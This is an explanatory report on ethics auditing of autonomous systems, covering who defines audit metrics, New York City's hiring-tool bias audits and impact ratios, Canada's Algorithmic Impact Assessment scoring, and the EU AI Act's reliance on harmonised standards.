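# Ethical auditing of autonomous systems: who defines the metrics, and the limits of existing frameworks

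## What an ethics audit measures, and who can set the measure

In an ethics audit, an auditor collects evidence about an autonomous system, or the organisation running it, compares that evidence with stated ethical criteria and reports a finding. An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions, or decides about people, without a human making each choice. Examples include drones, delivery robots, driverless cars, and software that ranks job applicants or predicts which defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that the US justice system uses to predict reoffending, and found bias against defendants of colour. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites the case to show what an audit can reveal.

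People agree on values fairly easily. By the time the AI Ethics Impact Group published *From Principles to Practice* (2020), there were well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines, and nearly all of them named values such as privacy, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The group, an interdisciplinary panel led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, observed that almost everyone accepts that algorithms should not discriminate. People disagree about how to define discrimination and how to check for it. Whoever decides those two questions determines much of what the audit will find.

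### Audit, assurance and impact assessment

The standard definition of an audit, set by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and reproduced on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* page, is a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the object of the audit fulfils the audit criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. The definition does not set the criteria. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow them to come from published standards, from law, or from policies written by the organisation itself or another interested party. An auditor can therefore follow the guidelines fully while judging an organisation against criteria that it wrote itself.

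Audits also differ in what they examine. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) distinguishes technical audits of a system's inputs or outputs, compliance audits of whether a team completed the required steps, inspections by a regulator over time, and sociotechnical audits of a system's effects on wider society. Most take place once the system is in use.

Assurance, a term from accountancy, is the wider activity of producing and communicating evidence that a system meets stated requirements. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides this work into measuring how a system functions, evaluating its risks and effects, and communicating the results, and lists audits among several techniques for doing so. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two more sharply,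 treating an audit as one large component of assurance. In its account, an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, to find what is wrong with it. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it.

Usage in the field is looser than this. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would use "assurance" for a product team's check of its own work, which is nearly the opposite of the third-party exercise Kim and colleagues mean. A reader who finds one of these terms in a company's report should check who the assessors were and what they did.

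An impact assessment anticipates how a system may affect individuals, groups or society. ISO's (2025) guidance on these assessments covers a system's foreseeable applications as well as the system itself. An impact assessment differs from an audit mainly in its output. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, point out that an impact assessment ends in something open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks, whereas the kind of audit they propose must end in a determination, such as pass or fail. For a delivery robot, the assessment might list blocked kerbs, startled guide dogs and lost courier jobs, while an audit would determine whether the robot keeps half a metre from pedestrians.

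### Internal, contracted and independent auditors

Internal auditors work for the organisation that built or runs the system. Contracted auditors are outsiders whom that organisation hires. Independent auditors have no contract with the organisation; they may be researchers, journalists, civil-society groups or public inspectors.

Many documents number the parties instead, but not always in the same way. *First party* means internal in all of them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European audit rules, uses *second party* for firms that sell audits to the developer and *third party* for organisations that have no contract with it. ISO uses *second party* for an audit of an organisation, typically a supplier, by a customer or other interested party, and counts certification as *third party*. A certifier paid by the organisation it audits is therefore a third party under ISO's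 scheme and a second party under the paper's.

The distinction matters because of conflicts of interest. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites audits outside AI in which auditees compromised auditors by selecting, paying or employing them, and used nondisclosure agreements to keep findings private. Verma and colleagues note that organisations seldom share the results of internal audits, so outsiders have little reason to trust them. But insiders can see data and design records that an outsider may never obtain. Lam and colleagues think it tolerable for auditees to pay auditors under rigorous safeguards, including a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and selection of the auditor by government. They also reserve the word "audit" for work with formal access to the system, which would exclude an outside investigation like ProPublica's.

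An auditor who is not on the auditee's payroll may still have no control over what the audit measures. Bogen judges independence by who controls which systems the inquiry covers, what questions the assessor may ask and whether the findings are made public. An outside firm that takes its questions from the developer does poorly by these criteria, however honest its staff.

### The criterion audit

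Lam and colleagues, all affiliated with the auditing firm BABL AI, give the most explicit account of an audit against criteria fixed beforehand. In what they call a *criterion audit*, an independent external auditor evaluates whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law or a standard. The criteria are verifiable conditions, and the system must meet all of them to count as compliant. Each criterion must be precise enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. Lam and colleagues also call for public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and publication of at least part of the result.

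The work proceeds in five steps:

1. The auditor learns what the system does and which surrounding processes matter.
2. The auditee submits documents as evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by watching the auditee's staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report giving the result on each criterion and an overall opinion.
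5. The system receives a certificate recording the outcome.

In this version the auditee runs the tests and the auditor verifies them. Lam and colleagues prefer this to direct testing, partly because it costs less at scale and partly because auditors who run their own tests may not be independent enough to judge them. They concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. Leaving the tests to the auditee also gives it influence over the measure, because it proposes every technical choice first. In an audit of hiring software, for example, someone must decide whether "selected" means invited to interview or hired. The auditee picks one and justifies it, and the auditor judges whether the justification holds.

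Auditors also make choices about what to measure, and can add to what the law requires. New York City's law on hiring software explicitly required only a statistical comparison of outcomes between groups. Lam and colleagues wrote fourteen criteria for audits under that law, six of which concern governance and risk assessment. They added those six because they thought the comparison would be unreliable without them, and they may well be right.

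Bogen recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range before they run a test, since anyone who sees the results first can choose a threshold that suits them. Fixing the criteria early also narrows the audit. Bogen arranges assessments on a scale from open exploration of possible harms to analysis with one defined metric. Analysis with a defined metric is better at prompting action, while open exploration is better at finding harms that nobody had listed. A criterion audit is closer to the single-metric end. Diakopoulos adds that some effects on society become visible only over a long period, so most kinds of audit miss them.

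### From a value to an observation

The AI Ethics Impact Group's VCIO model sets out how a word like "transparency" turns into something an auditor can check. The letters stand for four levels:

- A *value* is a general ethical concern that should guide action.
- A *criterion* defines when the system fulfils or violates the value.
- An *indicator* is a sign of whether the criterion holds, usually phrased as a question.
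- An *observable* is the answer to that question, as a number or as a grade on a scale.

One of the group's criteria for the value of transparency is disclosure of where the data sets came from. An indicator for this criterion is whether the developer has documented the data's origin, and the observables range from full logging with version control to no logging.

Each level depends on the one below, since an auditor can establish only what the observables show. Yet nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. The group says that every step down needs a new normative decision, which people have to argue for and negotiate. It uses an example from its member Christoph Hubig, in which everyone values the quality of a lake's water. People who drink from the lake want water fit for drinking, while those who fish in it want water that feeds the fish. Phosphate level is an indicator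 for both criteria, but a low reading is good for drinking and bad for fishing, even though both groups use the same measurement and neither has made an error.

Even the values at the top of the chain are open to dispute. In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) applied the model to a robot that scouts for radiological hazards. They added a level of principles between values and criteria, because a value describes a desirable state but not what a developer should do. They also moved transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability from the list of values to the list of principles. They argue that any such scheme needs adapting to the particular system.

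For a hypothetical delivery robot on a city pavement, the value is pedestrian safety, and the criterion is that the robot keeps a safe distance from people. The indicator is how often it passes someone too closely, and the observable is the share of passes at less than half a metre. Suppose the robot passes pedestrians 10,000 times in a month, and 150 of those passes, or 1.5%, are at less than half a metre. If the threshold between passing and failing the audit is 2%, the robot passes.

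### Four choices that can reverse the verdict

That result depends on four choices someone made: what to value, what to observe, where to set the threshold and whom to compare. Changing any one of them can turn the pass into a fail, even if the robot and its month of driving stay the same.

| Choice | First audit (pass) | Changed audit (fail) |
|---|---|---|
| What to value | Safety: 1.5% of passes are too close, limit 2% | Free use of the pavement: in 6% of passes the pedestrian has to stop or step aside, limit 2% |
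| What to observe | Distance alone: 1.5%, limit 2% | Distance and speed: 4% of passes are within a metre and faster than walking pace, limit 2% |
| Where to set the threshold | 1.5%, limit 2% | 1.5%, limit 1% |
| Whom to compare | All pedestrians together: 1.5%, limit 2% | Wheelchair and cane users separately: 10%, limit 2% for every group |

The last row is the easiest to miss. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 passes involved people using a wheelchair or a cane, and 40 of those were too close. That is a rate of 10%, nearly nine times the rate for everyone else, who had 110 close passes out of 9,600, or about 1.1%. Because wheelchair and cane users make up only 4% of the passes, the overall figure barely reflects this difference. Hiring audits usually compare groups using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.

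A comparison can also let a system pass when it would fail a fixed limit. A robot that comes too close 3% of the time fails if the limit is 2%, but passes if it only has to do better than bicycle couriers, who come too close 5% of the time.

Real audits have many indicators, so a threshold also needs a rule for combining them. The AI Ethics Impact Group proposed a label with a grade from A to G for each value, modelled on the energy label on household appliances. It considered either averaging the indicators or setting minimum requirements, so that one bad result lowers the grade regardless of the others. If the robot scores A for distance and G for speed near people, its safety grade is D by averaging and G under a strict minimum rule. The group preferred minimum requirements because it regards each indicator as a necessary condition that the others cannot offset, though it admitted that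 developers then gain little by exceeding the minimum on any one indicator.

Whether a system is acceptable depends on its setting as well as its grades. The group classifies settings by how much harm the system could do and how much the affected people depend on its decision. A grade of C might be enough for a robot in a fenced warehouse yard but far too low for one at a hospital entrance. The group left regulators and users to decide which grades are acceptable in each setting.

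### Who might make the choices

Five main groups can set the metrics for an ethics audit. Lawmakers can write a metric, and sometimes a threshold, into a statute or rule. Standards bodies and developers can supply the measures where a law states only a broad requirement. Expert auditors can derive criteria from ethical principles, or from a law's text combined with their own experience. Test engineers can turn a requirement into test scenarios and pass conditions for a drone or vehicle. Affected communities, the people who bear a system's effects whether or not they chose it, can say what counts as harm from their perspective, and some lead audits themselves.

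Almost any of these arrangements may be called "stakeholder-defined", because a stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, including its developer. Even when the term refers to the people the system affects, it covers three very different degrees of power.

In the strongest form of participation, affected people choose the metrics. Wheelchair users might tell the auditor to ignore passing distance and count how often the robot blocks a dropped kerb. The audit then measures something no one else had listed. The AI Ethics Impact Group comes close to this by calling for all stakeholders to negotiate the minimum requirements for each grade, although it had already suggested the values and indicators itself.

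Weighting metrics gives people less power than choosing them. Suppose the city or the developer has fixed the metrics, such as distance, speed and delay to pedestrians, and residents say how much each should count. Their answers can reverse the verdict when the robot does well on one metric and badly on another, but they cannot add a metric for the dropped kerb. A consumer reading the proposed ethics label is in much the same position, able to give privacy more weight than reliability but not to change how either is graded.

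In consultation, affected people give their views, but someone else makes every decision. The assurance process of Kim and colleagues includes interview questions for each group of stakeholders, including impacted communities, but the assessor scores the system against a rubric of best practices that the researchers compiled. Such interviews can turn up problems that a technical test would miss, but they do not give communities control over the rubric. A practical way to tell the three apart is to ask whether, if the affected people had disagreed with the organiser, the audit would have measured something else, combined the same measurements differently, or gone ahead unchanged with their objection on file.

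## Measures fixed in law: New York's hiring audits and Canada's impact score

Elected lawmakers can claim more authority than an auditing firm or a standards committee to choose what an audit measures, because voters can remove them. A measure set in law also applies to every firm equally, so none can gain an advantage by finding an auditor with easier criteria. If every firm reports the same quantity, outsiders can compare the results. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give the example of American carmakers, which must disclose fuel economy figures that the Environmental Protection Agency can check. A regulator also needs a stated measure before it can fairly penalise anyone for missing it.

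These advantages depend on how much the law fixes. New York City set a metric for hiring software but no threshold. Canada's federal government set thresholds for a risk score and attached duties to them, but departments calculate the score from their own answers to a questionnaire.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which employers use to screen or score people for hiring and promotion. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether their own software counts. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

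Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), set out the calculation that the auditor has to perform:

1. The auditor groups applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The categories are the ones that employers already use in reports to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws.
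2. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members whom the tool moves forward or places in a given class. If the tool scores people, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of the group whose scores are above the median of the whole sample.
3. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the group that did best. The result is the impact ratio.
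4. The auditor reports the rates and ratios, along with the number of applicants left out because their sex or race is unknown.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate, which gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

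The requirements stop there. No ratio, however low, counts as a failure or bars the employer from using the tool.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for Eticas.ai, a firm that sells bias audits, point out that the impact ratio is practical because an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants were really suitable. A metric based on the tool's mistakes would need that information, which employers rarely have for people they rejected. But equal ratios do not show that a tool judges applicants well, since software that picked them at random would score close to 1 for every large group. Equal ratios also do not show that a tool treats individuals fairly, since it may use something like spoken language as a stand-in for ethnicity. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino ask whether the city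 wanted proportional outcomes or equal treatment of individuals, because the impact ratio addresses only the first.

### The four-fifths rule

Most readers of these audits look for the number 0.8. It comes from 1978 federal guidelines, under which enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the women's ratio is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

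The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues note. It is not the legal standard for discrimination, so neither a ratio of 0.78 nor one of 0.85 settles by itself whether an employer has broken the law. Local Law 144 does not adopt the rule. Auditors and researchers apply it anyway because the city set no threshold of its own, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino even describe it as the metric on which the law relies.

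### How the city arrived at its metric

The Council required audits of a tool's disparate impact, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined the calculation in its rules. The metric therefore has only indirect approval from the elected members, who directly approved the duty to audit.

Employers, auditors and civil-society groups disagreed over the rules while the department was drafting them. Groves and colleagues studied the public comments and, according to Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying shaped both the definition of a covered tool and the narrow range of characteristics that the audits examine. The audits do not cover disability, pregnancy or age, although discrimination on those grounds has long been a concern in hiring. A tool that rejected every applicant over sixty could still have an impact ratio of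 1 for each sex and race.

The department also revised the metric for scoring tools. Its first draft compared groups' average scores, and an updated version compared the share of each group that scored above the median. With averages, a vendor could improve its result just by changing the scale. If women average 40 points and men 50, the ratio is 0.8. Adding 100 points to everybody's score keeps the candidates in the same order but raises the ratio to 140/150, or 0.93. The same change would not affect the share above the median, which depends only on the order of the candidates.

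The median has a different fault: employers do not generally advance half of their applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticised both versions in *Local Law 144*, arguing that a single summary figure can hide large differences elsewhere in the range of scores. All four worked for Holistic AI, a firm that went on to conduct many of the audits. In one of their theoretical cases, two groups have the same average and median of 50 points, but one group's scores cluster around the middle and the other's spread widely. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1 under either version of the rule. If the standard deviations are, for example, 6 and 14 points, an employer who interviews only people scoring above 65 will see about 0.6% of the clustered group and 14% of the widely spread group, a ratio of about 0.04.

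Filippi and colleagues then looked for the same problem in real data, using a recruitment company's scores for about 77,000 candidates. The company had trained ten models that scored candidates from 0 to 100, and it used 50 as its cut-off. For each model, they compared the impact ratio at the median with the ratio at the company's cut-off, once for gender and once for ethnicity. In four of these twenty comparisons, the two ratios fell on different sides of 0.8 for at least one group. In three of the four, a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cut-off but not at the median. The company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where Filippi and colleagues had expected little difference. The difference could be much larger for an employer who takes only the top few per cent.

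Filippi and colleagues proposed two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other reports the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both would flag the case of the two groups with different spreads. They would also count cut-offs that no employer uses, unless the auditor gave more weight to the likely ones, which the formulas allow. Reporting the ratio at each employer's chosen cut-off would be simpler, but a vendor that sells one tool to many employers would then need a separate result for each.

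### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. A team member read each report, and the team combined all the results in a single dataset.

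In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. An earlier count by Wright and colleagues found 96% of 386 ratios above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because an audit reports many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it among the 53%. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined.

The results were less comparable than one would expect from a metric fixed in law. Dividing by the highest rate cannot give a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparator. In some tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants beside it. Two of the tools, including a plagiarism detector, "selected" people for an unwanted outcome, so the group with the highest rate had done worst. Gerchick and colleagues left those two out of their analysis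 of the ratios.

#### Where the data came from

The rules call for historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, but allow an auditor to use "test data" if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% did not make the source clear. Some of the test data had little or no connection with the tool. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which would tend to give every group a similar rate whatever the tool did. In another, the data produced equal selection rates for every group.

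Auditors may pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool, even for different kinds of job, and an employer can rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools sold by HireVue. An applicant who read one of these reports could not tell how the tool had treated that company's applicants. The law sets no limits on where the data come from or how old they may be. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the applicants in some audits were not from New York, based on the audits' population breakdowns.

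#### Small groups and missing applicants

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The exemption avoids ratios based on too few people to mean much, but it also leaves Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants out of many audits. Combining race with sex puts more people in groups below the limit. In the census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino reproduce, non-Hispanic New Yorkers of two or more races make up 3.4% of the city's population, with women accounting for 1.83% and men for 1.57%. If applicants matched the city's population, an auditor would have to report the ratio for the whole group but could omit the separate ratios for its women and men.

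A larger gap comes from applicants who don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, some applicants were left out of the calculations for this reason, and in several audits they far outnumbered the applicants whose details were known. The law requires the auditor to report how many there are but excludes them from the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants of unknown group could change the impact ratio. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and the audit has *x* applicants of unknown group. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if none of them advanced, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if all of them did. Dividing both limits by the rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

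If the example of 100 men and 100 women also included 20 applicants who did not state their sex, and all 20 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 33% (40/120) to 50% (60/120), depending on how many of the 20 were selected. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio for women would be between 0.67 and 1. The reported ratio of 0.8 may therefore meet the four-fifths rule when the true ratio does not, or may understate how well women did.

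Where the audits disclosed enough to do this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. That figure includes ratios that were already below 0.8 as published, and it assumes for each group in turn that everyone with missing details belonged to it, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely, so it does not mean that 70% of groups fared badly. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, though they doubt that assumption too. Either way, a substantial share of the published ratios cannot establish whether a tool's true ratio is above or below 0.8, and for the smallest groups a handful of missing records makes almost any value possible.

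#### Verdicts without a pass mark

Because the law sets no pass mark, auditors and vendors have supplied their own. One dashboard marked every result green, meaning "clear", for an audit that used only test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no bias influenced its screening features, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

Gerchick and colleagues also describe how BABL AI, the firm behind the criterion audit, reported whether each tool had "passed", including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool. The audits they cite are of a matching tool from the vendor Eightfold. They agree with BABL AI that an audit should end in a determination, but they want published guidelines for turning results into a verdict, so that the auditor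 does not decide alone what a pass means. They also recommend that auditors examine more characteristics than race and sex, measure disparities across the whole range of scores and publish the uncertainty that missing data creates.

### The same ratio applied to AI agents

Companies have begun to give screening decisions to agents built on large language models, and researchers now apply the impact ratio to these agents. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's decisions on job applications, loans and medical triage. Its hiring tests are based on the federal guidelines of 1978 and on Local Law 144. The model reads an invented applicant's profile, decides whether to advance the person and gives a score from 0 to 100. Each profile exists in six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Morla and colleagues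 then calculate each group's impact ratio, as an auditor in New York would.

A ratio of 0.7 in a New York audit may come from the tool's bias or from real differences between the applicants. In this test, all six applicants have the same qualifications, so only the name or random variation can explain a difference. But a name can also suggest social class, and the test cannot separate that from race.

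Random variation was the main difficulty, because a language model may give different answers to the same input. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues had compared the spread of scores across the six names with the difference between two runs on the same profile. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial disparity. But six random scores will usually lie further apart than two. If the noise follows a bell curve, the expected spread among six is 2.25 times the expected difference between two even when names have no effect, so most of the apparent disparity came from comparing six scores with two.

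New York's ratio is open to a similar error because it compares every group with the one that has the highest rate. The more groups there are, and the smaller they are, the more likely it is that chance alone will put one group's rate below four-fifths of the highest. This may partly explain why low ratios appeared in the city's audits only in comparisons involving race, which have many groups, and never in the comparison by sex, which has two. An impact ratio alone does not show how much of the difference between groups is due to chance.

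After correcting the method, Morla and colleagues analysed 7,909 decisions by four models. In four of the hiring tests, names still had a consistent effect on scores. White men's names scored lowest, the reverse of what such audits usually find. The effect was small, at most about a third of the standard deviation between repeated answers to the same input. Morla and colleagues warn against generalising from four models, three of which came from one company. The tests also differ from an agent's actual work because the model makes each decision in a single call and no tool runs, even in the version that lets the model request more information.

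In that version, Morla and colleagues also record how often the model asks for further information before deciding and compare the groups, which the law's metric leaves out. An agent that required more evidence from Black applicants and then advanced every group at the same rate would have an impact ratio of 1, even though it had treated the groups differently.

### Canada's impact score

Canada's federal government scores the risk of a project instead of comparing outcomes between groups. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, launched in 2019, requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. The directive applies to administrative decisions about clients, such as whether someone receives a benefit. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*,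 it covers systems that only assist an officer as well as those that decide alone.

The assessment is an online questionnaire. In the current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and 41 questions about mitigation carry up to 77. Of the risk points, 55 are for data, 52 for impact and only 15 for the algorithm itself. The impact questions cover rights, health, economic interests and how easily the decision could be reversed.

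If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the project's risk score. Otherwise the score stays the same. The tool then assigns the project one of four levels based on its score as a percentage of the maximum. The duties in this table come from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who makes the final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
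| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the impact level.

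Small differences in the answers can change a project's level. Suppose a project has 90 risk points out of 169, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%, it qualifies for the deduction. The risk score then falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the project moves to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at Level III. At Level II, under the 2023 duties, the system could decide cases without a human and would no longer need the deputy head's approval.

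Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points. The other measures are worth 67, or 87% of the total, so a department could earn nothing for consultation and still qualify for the full deduction.

The treatment of unknown answers is harder to defend. Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions a department that knows less about its system may receive a lower risk score. New York's rules also do not penalise missing information, because they exclude applicants of unknown race or sex from the ratios.

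In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a machine-learning system that helps prioritise the recalculation of benefit claims scored 30 points on an older version of the questionnaire. This low score placed the system at Level I, so it needed no peer review or public notice.

### Who wrote Canada's questions

Civil servants wrote the questionnaire, with advice from outside. Corriveau, a Justice Department lawyer on assignment at the Treasury Board Secretariat, proposed the idea in 2018 in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. Corriveau based part of the argument on a poll in which only 30% of Canadians found it acceptable for algorithms to decide who could receive government support such as employment insurance. Public distrust was one reason for having an assessment, though the poll did not show which questions to include.

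The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the meetings officials held while drafting the directive, between October 2017 and March 2019. More than 100 people from federal departments attended a workshop in January 2018, and 120 from industry, academia and government attended an event that May. The Secretariat also consulted the Privacy Commissioner, universities and research bodies in Toronto and Montreal, and a civil-society group called the AI Impact Alliance. It posted drafts publicly on GitHub and Google Docs, an official told a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). The timeline lists no organisation of benefit claimants or immigration applicants, whose cases these systems would handle.

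In 2022 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted more widely, hearing from more than 30 groups, including the Canadian Human Rights Commission, trade unions and networks of federal employees from disadvantaged groups. Participants asked for clearer questions, stronger oversight and public deliberation, according to the Secretariat's summary. The 2023 revision added questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities. Cen and Alur counted 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in the version they described, and the questionnaire has since grown by more than a fifth. Officials can revise it without going back to a legislature, which makes errors easier to correct but also means the measure lacks the direct democratic authority that was the first argument for setting metrics in law.

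The Secretariat also sets the weights. Its staff told Kaye (2024), for *AI Governance on the Ground*, that they give each question points according to its importance relative to the others. The use of personal data, for example, adds points. Departments then answer the questions about their own systems and do not have to involve the Secretariat's team. One official, Benoit Deshaies, acknowledged that the quality of the assessments varied. IT departments had often completed the early ones without the legal or social expertise that many of the questions require. The Secretariat has also answered the questions itself, and the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists the assessment it published of its pilot of Knockri, a staffing tool.

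Lawyers who represent immigrants have found the supporting documents more useful than the score. William Tao, a lawyer in British Columbia who had criticised the process, told Kaye he was surprised when the immigration department published an analysis by gender and age alongside one assessment. From it, he and other lawyers learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system sorted applications, which they could not have worked out from the project's impact level alone.

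The impact level also does not show whether a system treats groups equally, because the questionnaire covers risks and safeguards and does not measure the system's decisions. The directive's 2023 text separately requires departments to develop processes for testing their data and models for unintended bias before launch, but it does not name a metric, so each department has to choose its own.

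## Laws that leave the measures to standards bodies or developers

Like Canada's rule on bias testing, broader laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and several American states leave the choice of metric to others. Lawmakers state what an autonomous system or its developer must achieve, and a standards committee, a minister or the developer decides how to measure it.

There are practical reasons for dividing the work this way. Parliaments can take years to pass or amend a law, while developers change their systems every few months. A measure written for software that ranks CVs may not fit an agent that interviews applicants. Specialists also know what they can measure and how a measure can go wrong, as Holistic AI's criticism of New York's median comparison showed. A law that covers exam scoring, credit checks and surgical robots could hardly set one figure for all of them.

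The EU has regulated products under its "New Approach" since 1985. Legislation sets only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical detail, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Companies are the main users of these standards because they want to know in advance what will count as compliance.

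### Requirements in words, measures in standards

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes many duties that apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

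For instance, a provider must give its system an "appropriate level" of accuracy and examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act sets no figure for either. A company selling hiring software must therefore look for discriminatory bias without knowing whether to calculate the impact ratio, compare error rates between groups or do something else, or what result would be bad enough to need fixing.

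Harmonised standards are supposed to answer such questions. These are European standards that the Commission requests in support of a law, and they come about in five steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover.
2. A committee of experts drafts the text. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.
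3. Interested parties comment on the draft through their national standards bodies, which then vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses whether the standard fulfils the request and the law.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A system that complies with a standard referenced in the Official Journal has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities would then have to prove that the system does not conform. A provider may ignore the standard and show compliance in some other way, but it then bears the full burden of proof.

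The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Its checklist for judging them calls for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for tests that others can reproduce. Officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

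### Most providers assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment to determine whether it meets the Act's requirements. For most uses, the provider does this alone, through a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design and development process matches that documentation.

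This table lists the main exceptions, combining the European Commission's *Article 43* with the dates and changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A *notified body* is an outside assessor that a national authority has designated.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, exams, credit and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
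| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires | 2 August 2028 |

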